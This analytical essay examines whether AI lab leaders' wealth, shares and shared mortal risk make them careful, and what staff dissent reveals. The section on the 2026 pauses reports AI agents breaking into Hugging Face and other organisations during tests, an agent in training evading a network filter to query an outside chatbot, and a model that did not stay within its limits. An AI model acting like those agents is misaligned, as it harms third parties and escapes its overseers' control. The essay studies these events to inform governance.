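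Shareholders could also sue to enforce Anthropic's duty to weigh its public purpose against profit. Delaware law allows this at a listed public benefit corporation if the shareholders suing together own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many Anthropic engineers will own enough to qualify, unlike a laid-off call-centre worker. Even an engineer who sued would probably lose, because a court would back directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved their decision.

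The Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the board, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. KSL reports that Anthropic has also used a stock exchange exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board committee for nominations and governance, which listed companies normally have to fill with independent directors. Once most founders have left, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. The staggered terms would make it harder for an outsider to take over the company but would do little to restrain people already in charge.

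Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes leads to a supply chain designation. Even leaders who sincerely want to limit what governments do with AI may find it expensive to keep their word.

Outside evaluators might at least notice if a lab's leaders broke their promises. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In an earlier, separate study by METR, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that had been most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports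 that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the details could help other labs go faster. That concern is reasonable, but a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence of misconduct. Evaluators would be a much stronger check if they could show such evidence to a regulator without asking the company first.

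## Checking whether personal exposure makes decision-makers careful

The shared-fate argument depends on the assumption that the risk to their own lives and fortunes gives a lab's leaders enough reason to be careful. If it did, outsiders would not need to check on them so closely. Economists have tested a similar idea on bankers, whose possible losses are easier to measure.

### Bankers with less to lose

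When an American national bank failed in the 1860s, its shareholders could owe its creditors additional money, up to the face value of their shares. If a banker who held shares could not pay, creditors could often take property his wife had brought to the marriage, because the law treated much of it as his. New laws then let wives keep their property separate, so a banker who married after his state passed such a law had less to lose from a bad loan.

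Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used these laws to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after one of the laws passed borrowed more relative to their own capital, admitted losses later and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Suppose two bankers each own $10,000 and each marry a woman with $20,000, one before the law and one after it. If both banks fail with large debts, the first couple could lose all $30,000, while the second would keep the wife's $20,000. The money Anthropic's founders took out in the listing is similarly protected, since the company's creditors normally have no claim on it.

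Comparing bankers by wedding date works well because few couples would have chosen theirs with a bank's loans in mind. Recently married bankers were probably younger, and young men may take more risks anyway. But age alone would not explain why the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability fell the most.

Personal exposure can make people careful, at least about a danger they understand. Every banker had seen borrowers default, and he could make his own bank safer by refusing a loan. A lab leader who stops development, however, may just let a rival take the lead.

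### Bank chief executives before 2008

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found almost the opposite at 95 American banks during the financial crisis of 2007–2008. They measured each chief executive's stake at the end of 2006 as the dollars he would gain from a 1% rise in the share price. Banks whose chief executives had stakes one standard deviation larger (about 4.7 times as many dollars) had stock returns 9.6 percentage points lower. Their return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital, was 10.5 points lower.

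The median chief executive in this group held shares and options worth more than eight times his total pay for 2006. More than three-quarters reported no share sales during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had bought protection against a fall in the share price. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million, about half the value of his shares, but the median loss was $5.1 million.

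The result depends partly on the measure, since the percentage of the bank that a chief executive owned had no reliable relation to the bank's stock returns. An unusually confident chief executive might also have kept more shares and taken bigger risks, in which case the shares did not cause the risk-taking. Still, the study found no sign that a big stake made a bank safer. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chief executives took risks that they mistakenly believed would benefit shareholders.

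The two studies are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes liability from ownership. A banker with liability loses money when things go badly and gains nothing when they go well, while a banker with shares can also profit from success. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of doubling a bank's share price and halving it. A shareholder with $10 million would end up with either $20 million or $5 million, an average gain of $2.5 million. A manager who owns no shares and would have to pay if the bank failed has good reason to refuse the gamble. Lab founders are in the shareholder's position, with a much larger possible gain.

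A gamble that is good for shareholders can be bad for everyone else. Fahlenbrach and Stulz note that deposit insurance, which repays customers when a bank fails, can make extra risk profitable for the bank's owners. An AI lab has no deposit insurance, but other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster it caused.

### Money taken out before the collapse

The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Many commentators argued that the banks' executives could not have had an incentive to gamble, because they had lost fortunes themselves. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, lost $931 million on paper as the share price fell from its peak. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, held shares worth $963 million at their peak and sold them for $61 million.

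In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann added up what the top five executives at each bank had taken out since 2000, in January 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the five executives' holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | more than $300 million | more than $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options, 2000–2008 | about $1.1 billion | about $850 million |
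| Total taken out | about $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |

Neither bank took back any of the bonuses. Investors who held their shares for the whole period lost most of their money, while the executives took out far more than their stakes had been worth at the start.

Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming, since they would otherwise have sold everything. But someone who can cash out after each good year has a reason to chase good years, even if that makes a later disaster more likely. Bebchuk and colleagues leave open whether this incentive influenced the executives' decisions.

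Anthropic's founders have sold a much smaller fraction of their shares than these bankers did. But they began with shares in a new company that had no products, so $280 million each is already an enormous gain. An analyst should redo this calculation in 2027, when the lock-up lets them sell more.

### The pilot who died with his passengers

Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, designed and piloted the Titan submersible, so he had as much to lose as anyone on board. In June 2023 it imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing Rush and the four others on board (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). Investigators concluded that the deaths were preventable and that Rush had ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations, according to MPR News (2025).

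OceanGate skipped the standard independent review of its submersible. When money was short, the company stored the vessel outdoors over a Canadian winter, and changes in temperature damaged the hull, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*. Investigators found that Rush's negligence contributed to the deaths of the four other people aboard. Had he survived, he might have faced criminal charges.

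Other people inspect an airliner, and its pilot cannot skip the inspection. Those are better reasons for passengers to trust him than his presence on board. Stockton Rush's death in the Titan submersible shows that a man can risk his own life in a machine after other people have warned him about it. But we can't tell from one accident how often people are careless with risks they share, because nobody investigates the many submersible pilots who come home safely.

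### Why people build what might kill them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares find it unsurprising that inventors endanger themselves. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the leaded petrol he promoted and insisted was safe. Both men probably underestimated the danger, and if a founder does the same, fear of death will do little to make them careful.

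Yudkowsky and Soares also blame the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect a project to go more smoothly than similar projects have. They compare lab leaders to a builder who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of problems at 20% at most. They particularly distrust optimism here because they think a lab must make a superintelligence safe on its first attempt. Valier's apprentice, by contrast, could develop better safety precautions after the explosion.

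Lab founders are also probably not typical of people who have thought about AI risk. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some people in 2015 already expected that making a superintelligence safe would be hard, and that none of them founded OpenAI.

Suppose building superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Ten people consider starting a lab. They estimate the risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 38%, for an average of 20%, which is correct. If each will accept a risk of up to 14%, the break-even risk for one of the hypothetical founders above, only the three most optimistic go ahead, and their estimates average about 6%. Fear of death stops the other seven, as the shared-fate argument predicts, but the three still expose everyone to a 20% risk.

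This can't be the whole explanation, because several people who run or advise labs say publicly that the risk is much higher than 6%, as the table shows. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind. Musk's figure comes from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which gives no date for it.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
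| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | by September 2026 | up to 20% | human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | more than 10% | human extinction within a decade |

The estimates describe different outcomes, so they don't show who is most worried. Amodei's 25%, for example, could include disasters that most people survive. The estimates are also very high by the standards of other professions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and a 10% risk is 10,000 times that.

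They think people in AI have grown used to such numbers by discussing them casually. Axios suggests, more charitably, that a lab employee who says 10% may only mean he is very uncertain about something unprecedented. Both may be right about some people, so a leader's conduct is a better guide than the number he gives.

Musk says he held back on AI for years because he did not want to make *Terminator* real. In June 2025 he said he had come to think it would happen with or without him, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. His reasoning matches Tan's race model, in which a rival deploys anyway.

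A few people may not think human extinction would be so terrible. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI system by rewarding success), has asked "is it so bad" if humans are not the final form of intelligent life. According to an account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Larry Page told Musk that different kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. Page is one of the two people who ultimately control Google DeepMind. He might value his own life as much as anyone does, but the shared-fate argument is less reassuring if someone in his position would accept what most people call a catastrophe.

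Yudkowsky and Soares are advocates who want to stop the race, and they present much of this as guesswork. They also choose their examples from people who came to harm, the same problem as with OceanGate. A founder could reply that he has looked at the risk carefully and expects his lab to reduce it.

### Harm too large to pay for

Lawsuits could give labs a reason to be careful even where fear of death does not. Someone who must pay for the accidents he causes should spend money on preventing them whenever that costs less than the expected harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what he owns. No court can collect money he does not have, so he ignores the part of the harm he could never pay for.

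Suppose a lab has $200 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A precaution that costs $5 billion would cut the chance to 1%. Society should want it, because it prevents $10 billion of expected harm. But the most the lab can pay is $200 billion, so the precaution saves the lab only 1% of that, or $2 billion, and the lab skips it.

That example assumes strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. The lab would need more than $500 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Under a negligence rule, the lab pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, the lab avoids liability by spending the $5 billion. Otherwise it faces an expected payment of 2% of its assets, so it takes the precaution once it has more than $250 billion. Shavell concludes that negligence rules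 work better when the people who cause harm can't pay for all of it, but still fail if those people have too little to lose.

A founder usually has less at stake in a lawsuit than his company does. Creditors can take the company's assets, which makes his shares worthless, but they normally cannot take his house or the money from shares he has already sold. Liability does not deter anyone from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

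### What the pauses of 2026 show

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

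OpenAI went further in September. An agent in training had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by stopping that run and pausing all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

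These decisions cost money and gave rivals time to catch up, so lab leaders do not ignore danger, but it is less clear which danger they were responding to. They had talked about extinction for more than a decade without pausing like this, and the Hugging Face attack did not threaten their lives. The attack could have made an abstract fear feel real, but outsiders cannot observe whether it did.

Fear of the law fits the timing better. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, and OpenAI could easily have afforded to compensate it, so the judgment-proof problem did not arise. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI labs when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to a separate Axios report. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry began on 9 September, too late to explain the August pause, but it could have influenced the later one.

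Reputation probably mattered too. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were likely responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet. OpenAI wants customers to give its agents access to their computers, and many stories like this would make them reluctant to do so.

The shelved model is the best evidence of caution for its own sake, because the warning came from internal tests, before a public release could harm customers. Even so, a release that went wrong could have brought lawsuits and bad publicity. If a lab paused after finding a danger that no outsider knew about and that would hurt nobody for years, that would be much stronger evidence that its leaders feared the danger itself.

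OpenAI paused more of its work than Anthropic did, even though Anthropic's founders had large shareholdings and Altman, by his own account, had no equity in OpenAI. This doesn't support the idea that owning shares makes leaders careful. The comparison proves very little, though, because it covers only two companies and OpenAI's agents had also done more damage.

On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei made a broader promise that the company would pace training and deployment for as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported. He argued that the listing would help by strengthening Anthropic's finances. That is plausible, since the roughly $79 billion the company raised for itself could cover many months of lost revenue.

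In the same message he talked about his father, who died of a disease that later became curable. Someone with that experience can sincerely fear both a reckless launch and a slow one.

Anthropic's promise includes no test that a model must pass and no penalty if the company breaks it. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic had already weakened an earlier commitment in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. The new promise will be easier to believe if Anthropic ever holds back a finished model while a rival is ahead.

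### Pay, insurance and boards

Some remedies give the decision to different people, and others try to change what decision-makers stand to lose. Deferred pay does the second by making executives wait years for part of their money. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that tying executives' pay more closely to long-term results would remove their incentive to pursue short-term gains. A lab could, for example, require founders to keep most of their shares for five years after each major release.

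The chief executives who lost heavily in 2008 had kept most of their shares, and deferring an executive's pay will not make him avoid a danger he does not see. Deferred shares also become more valuable if a gamble succeeds. The New England study suggests a different design, in which a founder puts cash in a locked account and loses it if the lab causes a specified kind of disaster. He would get no extra money if the lab did well, so the account would give him only a reason for caution, though it would do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

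A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already handed over. Bear Stearns and Lehman recovered none of their bonuses. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover some executive pay after correcting serious errors in their accounts. That rule covers pay based on financial results, and a lab with accurate accounts could cause a disaster without triggering it. A broader clawback would require someone to prove fault, perhaps years later, when the executive may have spent the money. If Anthropic's founders keep their charitable pledges, most of their money will belong to charities by then.

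Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem more directly. Suppose the law makes the lab in the earlier example insure against the full $1 trillion. An insurer that can see whether the lab takes the precaution might charge $10 billion with it and $20 billion without it. The lab then saves $10 billion by spending $5 billion, so it takes the precaution. If the insurer can't tell, it must charge the same price either way, and the lab has no financial reason to take the precaution. That is worse than having no insurance, when the precaution would at least have saved the lab an expected $2 billion.

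Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, draws the same distinction between insurers who can observe care and those who cannot. He also warns that minimum asset requirements can shut out people who own too little to meet them, even when their activity is worthwhile. In AI, that could protect the largest labs from new competitors.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, proposes compulsory insurance for the leading AI developers that would cover only catastrophic risks. He prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the labs it insures, so that each lab would have a financial reason to want the others to be careful. The insurer could inspect labs, set conditions, pay for safety research and refuse to cover a dangerous project. Trout would not let a lab meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns,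 because the lab would then be judging its own safety.

Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, though his argument does not depend on that interest. Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, but no lab has yet caused a catastrophe. Any insurer can also pay only a limited amount. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may be uninsurable, according to International Business Times Australia.

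Directors without equity, like Anthropic's trustees, lose no money when a delay lowers the share price. But they depend on executives for information and on staff to carry out their decisions. Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman were independent and held no equity, but he still returned as chief executive.

Directors who hold no equity can still be as optimistic about AI as any founder. In September 2026 OpenAI added Paul Christiano, its former head of alignment, to its board and safety committee. Axios reports that he expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if labs build it without better alignment methods. Appointing directors like him could offset founders' optimism if they can get enough of the other directors to vote with them.

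## Judging what staff dissent shows

Employees work with a new AI system every day, while directors learn about it mostly from executives and the public learns about it later. When an employee resigns in protest or signs an open letter, outsiders reasonably wonder what that employee has seen. But employees also have shares, friends at work and careers to protect, which affect whether they speak and what they say.

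An analyst can ask four questions about any act of dissent:

- What did it cost the person?
- What does the person still hold, such as shares in the lab or in a rival?
- What was the person in a position to know?
- Who stayed silent, and why might they have done so?

Dissent is stronger evidence of serious worry when staff give up a lot to express it, because people with mild worries rarely do. Suppose half of a lab's staff are seriously worried about its models. In a given year, 1% of the worried employees resign in protest, along with 0.01% of the others, who may have wanted to leave anyway. Then 99% of those who resign in protest are seriously worried. If the company instead circulates a letter it agrees with, perhaps 40% of the worried employees and 10% of the others sign it, so only 80% of the signers are seriously worried.

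Silence is harder to interpret. In this example, about half of the staff who don't resign are worried, the same share as among all staff, so an outsider learns almost nothing from knowing that someone still works there. Even among those who don't sign the letter, 40% are worried.

### The threat to leave OpenAI in 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him.

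Many people suspected that the staff were protecting their money. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. One employee told Business Insider the next month that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars in equity were at stake.

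The tender offer can't explain every signature. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so at least 325 of the signers had been there for less than a year. Employees that new would normally have had no vested equity to sell. But they might have hoped to sell in a later offer, and their unvested grants would have lost value if the company collapsed.

Staff may also have signed because they distrusted the board. The signers complained that the directors had given no written evidence for their allegations and were not competent to oversee the company. Staff could reasonably object to how the board had handled the dismissal even if they knew nothing about the reasons for it.

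Loyalty to Altman surely led some people to sign the letter, but two of the most senior signers, Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati, had complained about him in private. Sutskever had also voted to dismiss him. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and that Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in his memo to the board. When the letter came out, Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and wanted to reunite the company.

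Fear of collapse explains their signatures better than loyalty does. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that staff had been hearing that either Altman would return with a new board or the company would be destroyed, and that people were afraid to go against him. Toner has her own decision to defend, but Sutskever's behaviour supports her account. Fear of collapse also overlaps with the financial explanation, because the shares would have been worth little if OpenAI had collapsed.

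More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed, so there are too few non-signers to tell whether people with more equity were more willing to sign. Signing also carried very little risk. Microsoft's chief technology officer had publicly offered the staff jobs at matching pay, and OpenAI could hardly punish 700 people at once. Refusing may have been harder. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign and that few people wanted to work at Microsoft.

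The letter is good evidence that a lab's staff can overturn a board's decision. Most signers had not seen Sutskever's memo, however, so the letter is very poor evidence about whether the decision was right. It also gives reason to doubt that employees will restrain their leaders, since OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back a leader the board had removed.

### The resignations of early 2026

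Several senior people left AI labs during one week of February 2026. Their reasons had less in common than Tech Brew's *One exit after another* suggests by treating the departures as part of a wider ethical problem.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page resignation letter. He worried about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and said he planned to study poetry. He was not promoting a rival company, so there is little reason to doubt his sincerity, but it is hard to learn much about Anthropic from such a general complaint.

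Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, made a more specific complaint in The New York Times. She resigned over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT, to which users had confided a great deal about their lives. OpenAI says that it will label the advertisements and that they won't influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expects the company to weaken these promises because advertising gives it a strong incentive to override its own rules. Outsiders can check her prediction without knowing her motives or what shares she holds. Her resignation doesn't belong in a count of researchers who left because they feared extinction.

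The departures of two xAI co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, don't look like dissent. They left in the same week with friendly farewells, and Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who worked on safety, in early January. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. Outsiders can't tell whether these objections contributed to her dismissal, but any colleague who believes they did has a reason to keep quiet, even if mistaken.

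### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of several leading labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signers included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Signature counts range from more than 1,100 to more than 1,300. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) gives the higher figure.

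Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their staff were unlikely to lose their jobs for signing it. Its proposal would also apply to the whole industry, so an engineer who would hate to see her own lab stop while a rival continued could still happily sign it, as Tan's race model would predict.

Over a thousand people who build AI put their names to the idea of slowing down, so their employers will find it harder to claim later that only outsiders want this. It is much less clear what the people who did not sign think. Even if every signer had worked at Anthropic, about three-quarters of its staff, by its headcount at the listing, would not have signed. Some of them may have thought the letter went too far, others may have thought it was too weak to bother with, and some may never have read it.

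A promise to resign if the lab crossed a particular line would be much better evidence of how strongly employees felt. Few people would want to make that promise alone, but they could agree that it would take effect only once 500 colleagues had made it too. The companies would probably not endorse a letter containing that promise.

Nolan suggests that the concern behind the July letter partly prompted the later training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The concern may have helped, but both companies' AI systems had also just broken into other organisations' computers, so it is impossible to say how much the signatures contributed.

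Employees sometimes get more by objecting to a single decision. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). He told staff he had no plans to give it another $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to trace the pressure on him. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such objections work partly because companies fear losing the talent they need. But Brockman's concession cost OpenAI nothing and saved him $25 million. Giving up a profitable model would be a much larger concession for the company.

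### Jacob Coxon

Coxon gave up his equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, a far greater sacrifice than signing a letter of dissent. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he says that he had been there for four months and that employees must stay for six before any equity vests.

Suppose his grant was worth $4 million and vested over four years. If he had waited two more months to resign, he would have kept an eighth of it, or $500,000, and still lost the other $3.5 million. Few people would give up that much to leave a job two months early, so it is reasonable to believe he was sincere.

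He knew a lot about his colleagues from about three years of work, mostly at OpenAI, on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In his view, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported much of this. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Three people from Anthropic said similar things under their own names, which is strong evidence of what people there believe. It is weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, because colleagues who read the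 same papers and spend time together can all make the same mistake.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Admitting that he had seen no such compromise makes him more credible, because someone who only wanted to damage Anthropic would have left it out. He resigned over a prediction, so his resignation is not evidence that Anthropic had broken its own rules. Four months is also too short to see how a company behaves under every kind of pressure.

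His OpenAI shares make his criticism a little harder to judge. They gave him a reason to want OpenAI to do well, so criticizing it went against his interests, but criticizing Anthropic did not, because OpenAI might gain if its rival got into trouble. However, he wanted both companies to slow down, which could easily have made his shares less valuable.

At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked why he had not given these shares up. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said that he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He added that he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he committed to giving the full value to AI safety organisations after people mocked him online. Wanting to keep the money made him look like a hypocrite, but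 it did not affect whether he was right about the race.

Coxon told the Stanford audience that he was unsure he had been right to leave and that he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research. He didn't rule out going back to an AI lab. If he is right that a lab might hire him again, resigning may have harmed his career less than it would harm the career of someone with more ordinary skills.

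David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, gave up less of his original equity but probably knew more about how his company handled safety. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On a standard four-year schedule, seven-eighths of his first grant would have vested. In an Atlantic essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's approach of looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Robinson's resignation deserves more weight than Coxon's as evidence of whether OpenAI tests its models carefully, even though Coxon gave up more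 money.

### Does equity silence staff or free them?

Equity might discourage employees from dissenting, because dissent threatens its value, or it might free them to dissent, because rich people can afford to quit. Robinson's case fits the second hypothesis. Earlier resignations over safety also fit it, particularly at Google, where Mills notes that researchers left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon's case is harder to place because he left Anthropic without any of its equity, but his OpenAI shares may have made it easier for him to do so.

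Employees who leave forfeit their unvested equity, and anyone with unsold shares loses money by saying something that lowers the share price. A lock-up on vested shares gives an employee no reason to stay, but she has reason to hope the price holds until she can sell.

This second effect is tiny for one person. Suppose an engineer has $10 million in shares that she can't sell yet, and her public criticism lowers the price by 0.1%. She loses $10,000, but her colleagues, who together hold about $235 billion in equity, lose $235 million. Facing them may be much harder for her than losing the $10,000. Even widely read criticism may have little effect on the price. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and Anthropic still carried out the largest stock market listing in history two months later.

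A company can silence people much more effectively by threatening to take back their shares, as OpenAI's old exit agreements did.

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages during 2027. Both hypotheses predict more criticism from people who have sold their shares, because a sale gives them banked wealth and also reduces what they can lose if the price falls. A rise in criticism next year would therefore fit either. More careful comparisons could tell them apart:

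| Comparison | If equity silences staff | If wealth frees staff |
|---|---|---|
| Two engineers have banked the same amount, but one has many more unsold or unvested shares | The one with more shares is quieter | Little difference |
| Two engineers have the same unsold and unvested shares, but one has banked much more | Little difference | The richer one is more likely to resign or speak out |
| The weeks just before staff can sell | Fewer critical statements | Little change |
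| Staff sell, but most of their equity has not vested | Few resign | More resign |

Both effects could also be real. A researcher with $20 million in the bank and another $20 million due to vest might feel free to criticise her employer at a meeting and still not want to resign.

Comparing early employees with recent ones would be misleading. The early ones have most of the equity, but most of them also came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). If they speak out more in 2027, it might be because they always cared more about the dangers of AI. A better comparison would be between people who joined at about the same time, or between the same people before and after they sell their shares.

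A simple count of departures would be a misleading measure of dissent, since people who suddenly have $10 million may leave to travel or look after their children. An analyst should look at how many of those who leave criticise the company and what they say.

### The first weeks after the listing

It is too early to run this test properly. KSL reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The criticism that followed the November listing came mostly from people who had already left or would not give their names.

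Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on its first day of trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems without human help. Coxon spoke there and accused the company of planning to start doing this as early as next year.

A week later Shaya Zarkesh, who had led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, published an essay addressed to his former colleagues. He had joined in October 2024 and resigned about three months before he wrote it. On a standard schedule, about 46% of his original grant would have vested by then, so he gave up more than half of it shortly before the listing. His resignation counts against the idea that people with a lot of unvested equity will stay until it vests.

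*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how a belief in Anthropic's good intentions can justify almost anything that keeps it ahead, which is close to the logic of Tan's saviour premium. Zarkesh thinks this belief gives people at Anthropic an incentive to distrust OpenAI, because the case for racing is weaker if OpenAI can be trusted. He also credits the company with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving researchers to safety work. The letter is more useful than a general warning because his former colleagues can compare each step of the argument with what they have seen.

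Current employees were more guarded. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described debates over unreleased models at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones entirely. Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would put profits first.

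The anonymity of Mills's two dozen sources fits the silencing hypothesis, but they had other reasons to withhold their names. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI had not yet listed its shares, so a stock market lock-up can't explain its employees' caution. Some of the sources may have been outsiders, since Mills also spoke to people who worked at neither company.

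Anthropic then did some of what its critics wanted. Two weeks after the listing, Amodei announced that the company had postponed some model launches, delayed training its next generation of models from November to January and reassigned more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. These changes make the silencing hypothesis harder to test. If few employees resign in protest next spring, those who stay may be protecting their shares, or they may think the company has started to listen.

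### The people who stay

The public hears from people who quit but hardly ever from those who were persuaded to stay. Suppose 100 employees come to doubt that their lab should exist. Ten resign and publicly explain why. Colleagues convince 60 that the lab does more good than harm, and the other 30 stay despite their doubts.

Anyone who listens only to the ten who speak out will miss the reasons that changed 60 other employees' minds, and some of those reasons may be good. The silence of the other 90 doesn't prove that the staff are happy, because 30 of them still disagree. Even the lab's managers may not know how many silent dissenters there are, since an employee who wants a promotion has little reason to tell them.

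Zarkesh's letter suggests that leaving can change a person's mind. He says he did not see the full extent of his motivated reasoning (reasoning towards the conclusion one wants) until he had left the company and spoken to hundreds of people. He adds that few people leave Anthropic, so few have had that experience. Money plays almost no part in his explanation. He thinks people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, which would keep some of them quiet even if they had no shares.

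People who have quit can fool themselves too. Someone who has given up a good job and half his equity will want to believe he was right. Zarkesh also spent his first months outside Anthropic talking to journalists, people in AI safety and employees of other labs. Someone who stayed and spent those months talking to Anthropic's customers might have become more confident in the company.

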